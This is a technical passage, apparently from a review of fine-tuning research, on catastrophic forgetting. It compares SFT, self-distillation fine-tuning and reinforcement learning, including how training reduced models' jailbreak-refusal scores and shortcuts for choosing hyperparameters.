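Choosing hyperparameters by task score alone gave 2.2 points more gain and 7.1 points more forgetting. Limiting forgetting to 2 points would also have selected a setting with a gain of 34.6, and a limit of 3 points would have allowed a gain of 35.6.

The first rule gives a point of general ability the same weight as a point on the task, which won't suit everyone. The exact weighting hardly matters here, because only someone who values general ability less than about a third as much as chemistry (2.2 divided by 7.1) would prefer the setting with the higher task score.

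Maximising the task score isn't always harmful. On ToolUse and MBE, it led to the same SFT setting as the first rule. The ToolUse scores are probably slightly inflated, though, because Joshi and colleagues used the same 97 questions to choose settings and report results. For the other tasks, they used separate questions for each purpose.

A larger problem with both rules is that they use an average, which can hide large changes on individual benchmarks. The Science model that lost 1.4 points on average had lost 9.0 on IFEval and gained 5.8 on coding.

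### What happened to refusal

Refusal scores fell in every model chosen by the first rule. The table gives the results for SFT, in percent, where higher is better.

| Training | 7B, WildJailbreak | 7B, WildGuardTest | 14B, WildJailbreak | 14B, WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.5 | 77.2 | 32.8 | 79.8 |
| Science | 18.0 | 75.1 | 24.9 | 77.9 |
| ToolUse | 17.6 | 73.8 | 26.6 | 78.2 |
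| MBE | 10.7 | 65.2 | 15.2 | 73.5 |

Training on Science lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's average ability by only 1.3 points but cut its WildJailbreak score by a quarter. Training on the legal questions halved that score in both models. A developer who needs a model to resist jailbreaks should therefore set a separate limit for that test, since the average can change little when the score falls sharply. Joshi and colleagues report one score per test, so the results don't show whether the models also refused harmless requests more often.

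Refusal, coding, mathematics and instruction following all require the model to write an answer. At the highest learning rate, average scores across these abilities fell by 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method, while scores on the multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 8. Lin and colleagues also saw milder losses on multiple-choice tests.

This pattern suggests that a high learning rate may damage a model's ability to produce a usable answer more than it damages the model's knowledge. Joshi and colleagues can't tell from their current tests, because the written ones cover different abilities from the multiple-choice ones. They recommend testing the same ability in both forms.

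### Does it matter who wrote the answers?

Others attribute forgetting to the source of the training answers. According to Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT mainly because it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it writes during training. SFT is off-policy, since the model learns from answers someone or something else wrote.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a probability curve that has two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on outside answers stretches the curve to cover the new task and draws probability away from the old hump. On-policy training, which uses the model's own samples, mostly moves the new hump and leaves the old one in place. This advantage depends on starting with two humps, because when the curve started with only one, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than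 training on outside answers.

#### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turned this idea into self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a training method that needs only example answers. SDFT uses one model as both student and teacher. The student gets a question and generates its own answer. The teacher, a slightly older copy of the model, gets both the question and the example answer. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

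With x for the question, y* for the example answer and ŷ for the student's answer, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where θ stands for the student's weights and θ̄ for the teacher's. After each step the teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the student's, typically 1% to 5%. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a teacher with frozen weights taught less well, and that using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable.

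The example answer makes the teacher much better than the student. On ToolUse, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them with one. The teacher also stayed closer to the base model than a model trained with SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26. SDFT can still change a model a great deal, because it treats the teacher's probabilities as the full target. *iSDFT* (2026) describes this as giving new learning the greatest possible weight.

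Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and SDFT in their ToolUse experiment. SFT scored 63.2% on the task and 56.0% on the six general tests. SDFT scored 70.6% on the task and 65.4% on the general tests, where the base model scored 65.5%. But they chose the settings for both methods by task score alone.

With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT scored 66.3% and 63.5% in Joshi and colleagues' runs, compared with 67.4% and 64.4% for their own SDFT runs. The difference in general ability shrank from more than 9 points to less than 1. Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing forgetting as severe as Shenfeld and colleagues reported for SFT, and don't know why. With the lower settings, a model that learned Science and then ToolUse also kept its chemistry about as well with SFT as with SDFT.

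SDFT also needs careful tuning. On Science, the setting with the best task score scored about 1.3 points higher than the one chosen by the first rule, but caused 3.2 points more forgetting. Even with the first rule, SDFT reduced resistance to jailbreaks more than SFT did on this task. Resistance fell to 13.4% with SDFT and 18.0% with SFT in the smaller model, and to 19.0% with SDFT and 24.9% with SFT in the larger one.

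SDFT's main advantage is that it works well over a wider range of learning rates than SFT. But it takes more computation to train. Joshi and colleagues estimate about 1.9 times as much as SFT, and Shenfeld and colleagues estimate 2.5 times. SDFT also requires a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it did worse than SFT on Science.

#### Reinforcement learning at the same tasks

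Joshi and colleagues also revisited four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, using the same training data and changing only the SFT settings. They lowered the learning rate and reduced the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32. Each cell gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tests, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, high rate | SFT, lower rate | Reinforcement learning |
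|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The new settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases and also improved learning on MMLU. Reinforcement learning kept a small advantage in the one-billion-parameter model, where it caused less forgetting on both tasks and improved learning more on MMLU.

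Chen and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They lowered the SFT learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ and found less forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same task score even after ten epochs. Batch size may explain some of the disagreement. For every 1,000 examples, ten epochs with batches of 128 take about 78 steps, while two epochs with batches of 16 take 125. The two experiments also differ in their data, because Chen and colleagues used answers the base model had written.

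#### Changing only the author

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning change several things at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, designed a cleaner test. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama student to match a larger Llama teacher's probabilities on text written by either model. They tested medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning with three seeds, and ran similar experiments on Qwen models.

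At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven general tests changed by at most 1.3 points, whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Task accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in all these conditions when the KL divergence had the same direction as in the SDFT loss above. In a further series with more learning rates, training on the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's.

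This is strong evidence that on-policy text isn't what protects old abilities, at least in small models learning from a teacher of the same family. Results could still differ with an ordinary SFT dataset, because its answers may come from people or an unrelated model. The student's own text did help it solve harder arithmetic problems than the ones it trained on.

#### A legal exam on which SDFT does better

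Of the three tasks, SDFT clearly beat SFT only on MBE. With settings chosen by the first rule, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 points of general ability with SDFT, compared with a gain of 23.3 and a loss of 9.9 with SFT. Its mathematics score fell by about 19 points after SFT and by only 2 after SDFT. SDFT also did better on the larger model, which gained 24.6 points and lost 3.0, compared with 19.9 and 5.3 with SFT.

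The difference was even greater when forgetting was limited to 3 points. The smaller model then gained 18.5 points with SDFT and 7.3 with SFT. No SFT setting in the search combined a large gain with little forgetting on this task.

Joshi and colleagues don't explain why the legal task is different. One possible reason, based on Lin and colleagues' theory, is that the written explanations in the legal training data may contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so SFT would need very small steps to avoid damage. SDFT would train on fewer such tokens because the student writes the text itself. Nobody has tested this. Many of the legal test questions reword training questions, so some of the gain from any method is recall.

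### No warning during training

Both rules require testing old abilities after every run, which takes a lot of compute. A signal from the training run itself that predicted forgetting would take much less. Joshi and colleagues looked for one in the task loss and in three measures of how far the weights had moved, each in absolute terms and relative to the size of the weights. None of them differed noticeably between the settings that caused severe forgetting and those that didn't.

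A model can therefore lose half its ability to resist jailbreaks without any sign of it in the loss curve. Distance from the base model's weights may also fail to reveal the loss because the direction of a weight change matters as well as its size, as in Watts and colleagues' approximation.

Training loss may still be useful for setting the learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much forgetting a single step can cause. The bound is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss, and the paper proposes a low rate while the loss is high and a higher rate as it falls. For example, the rate could double when the loss drops to a quarter of its earlier value, leaving the bound unchanged. The bound doesn't measure how much the model has actually forgotten, so it can't replace testing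 the model's old abilities.

Joshi and colleagues had no warning sign to rely on, so they looked for ways to do less testing. Most of the nine abilities rose and fell together across settings, so a few of them might stand in for the rest. Of the 84 possible sets of three, 23 led to exactly the same choices as the full suite on Science, for both SFT and SDFT. From these, they picked MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, which cover knowledge, mathematics and refusal. This set also led to the same choices as the full suite on ToolUse and MBE.

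The result didn't depend on a lucky choice of set. Of the 23 sets, 12 led to exactly the right choices on both of the other tasks. For 20 of the 23, the worst error lowered gain minus forgetting by less than 1 point, and for the other three by less than 1.4 points. The shortcut reduces testing but not training, and it still needs one task on which someone has run the full suite. Because it is designed to reproduce a choice based on the average, it can also miss damage to a single ability.

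A second shortcut reduces the number of training runs. It starts with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate. If forgetting exceeds 2 points, the search moves to the lower learning rates; otherwise, it moves to the higher ones, halving the range each time. It then tries the next larger batch size, starting from the best setting so far, and continues only if that helps.

Joshi and colleagues checked this search against their finished SFT runs with the 7-billion-parameter model. It needed to test 4 settings per task instead of 21. On Science and ToolUse it found the same setting as the full search, but on MBE its choice was 2.72 points worse by the first rule. The best MBE setting by that rule caused 9.9 points of forgetting, and the search moves towards lower learning rates once forgetting passes 2 points. For a developer who wouldn't accept that much forgetting, missing this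 setting might not be an error.
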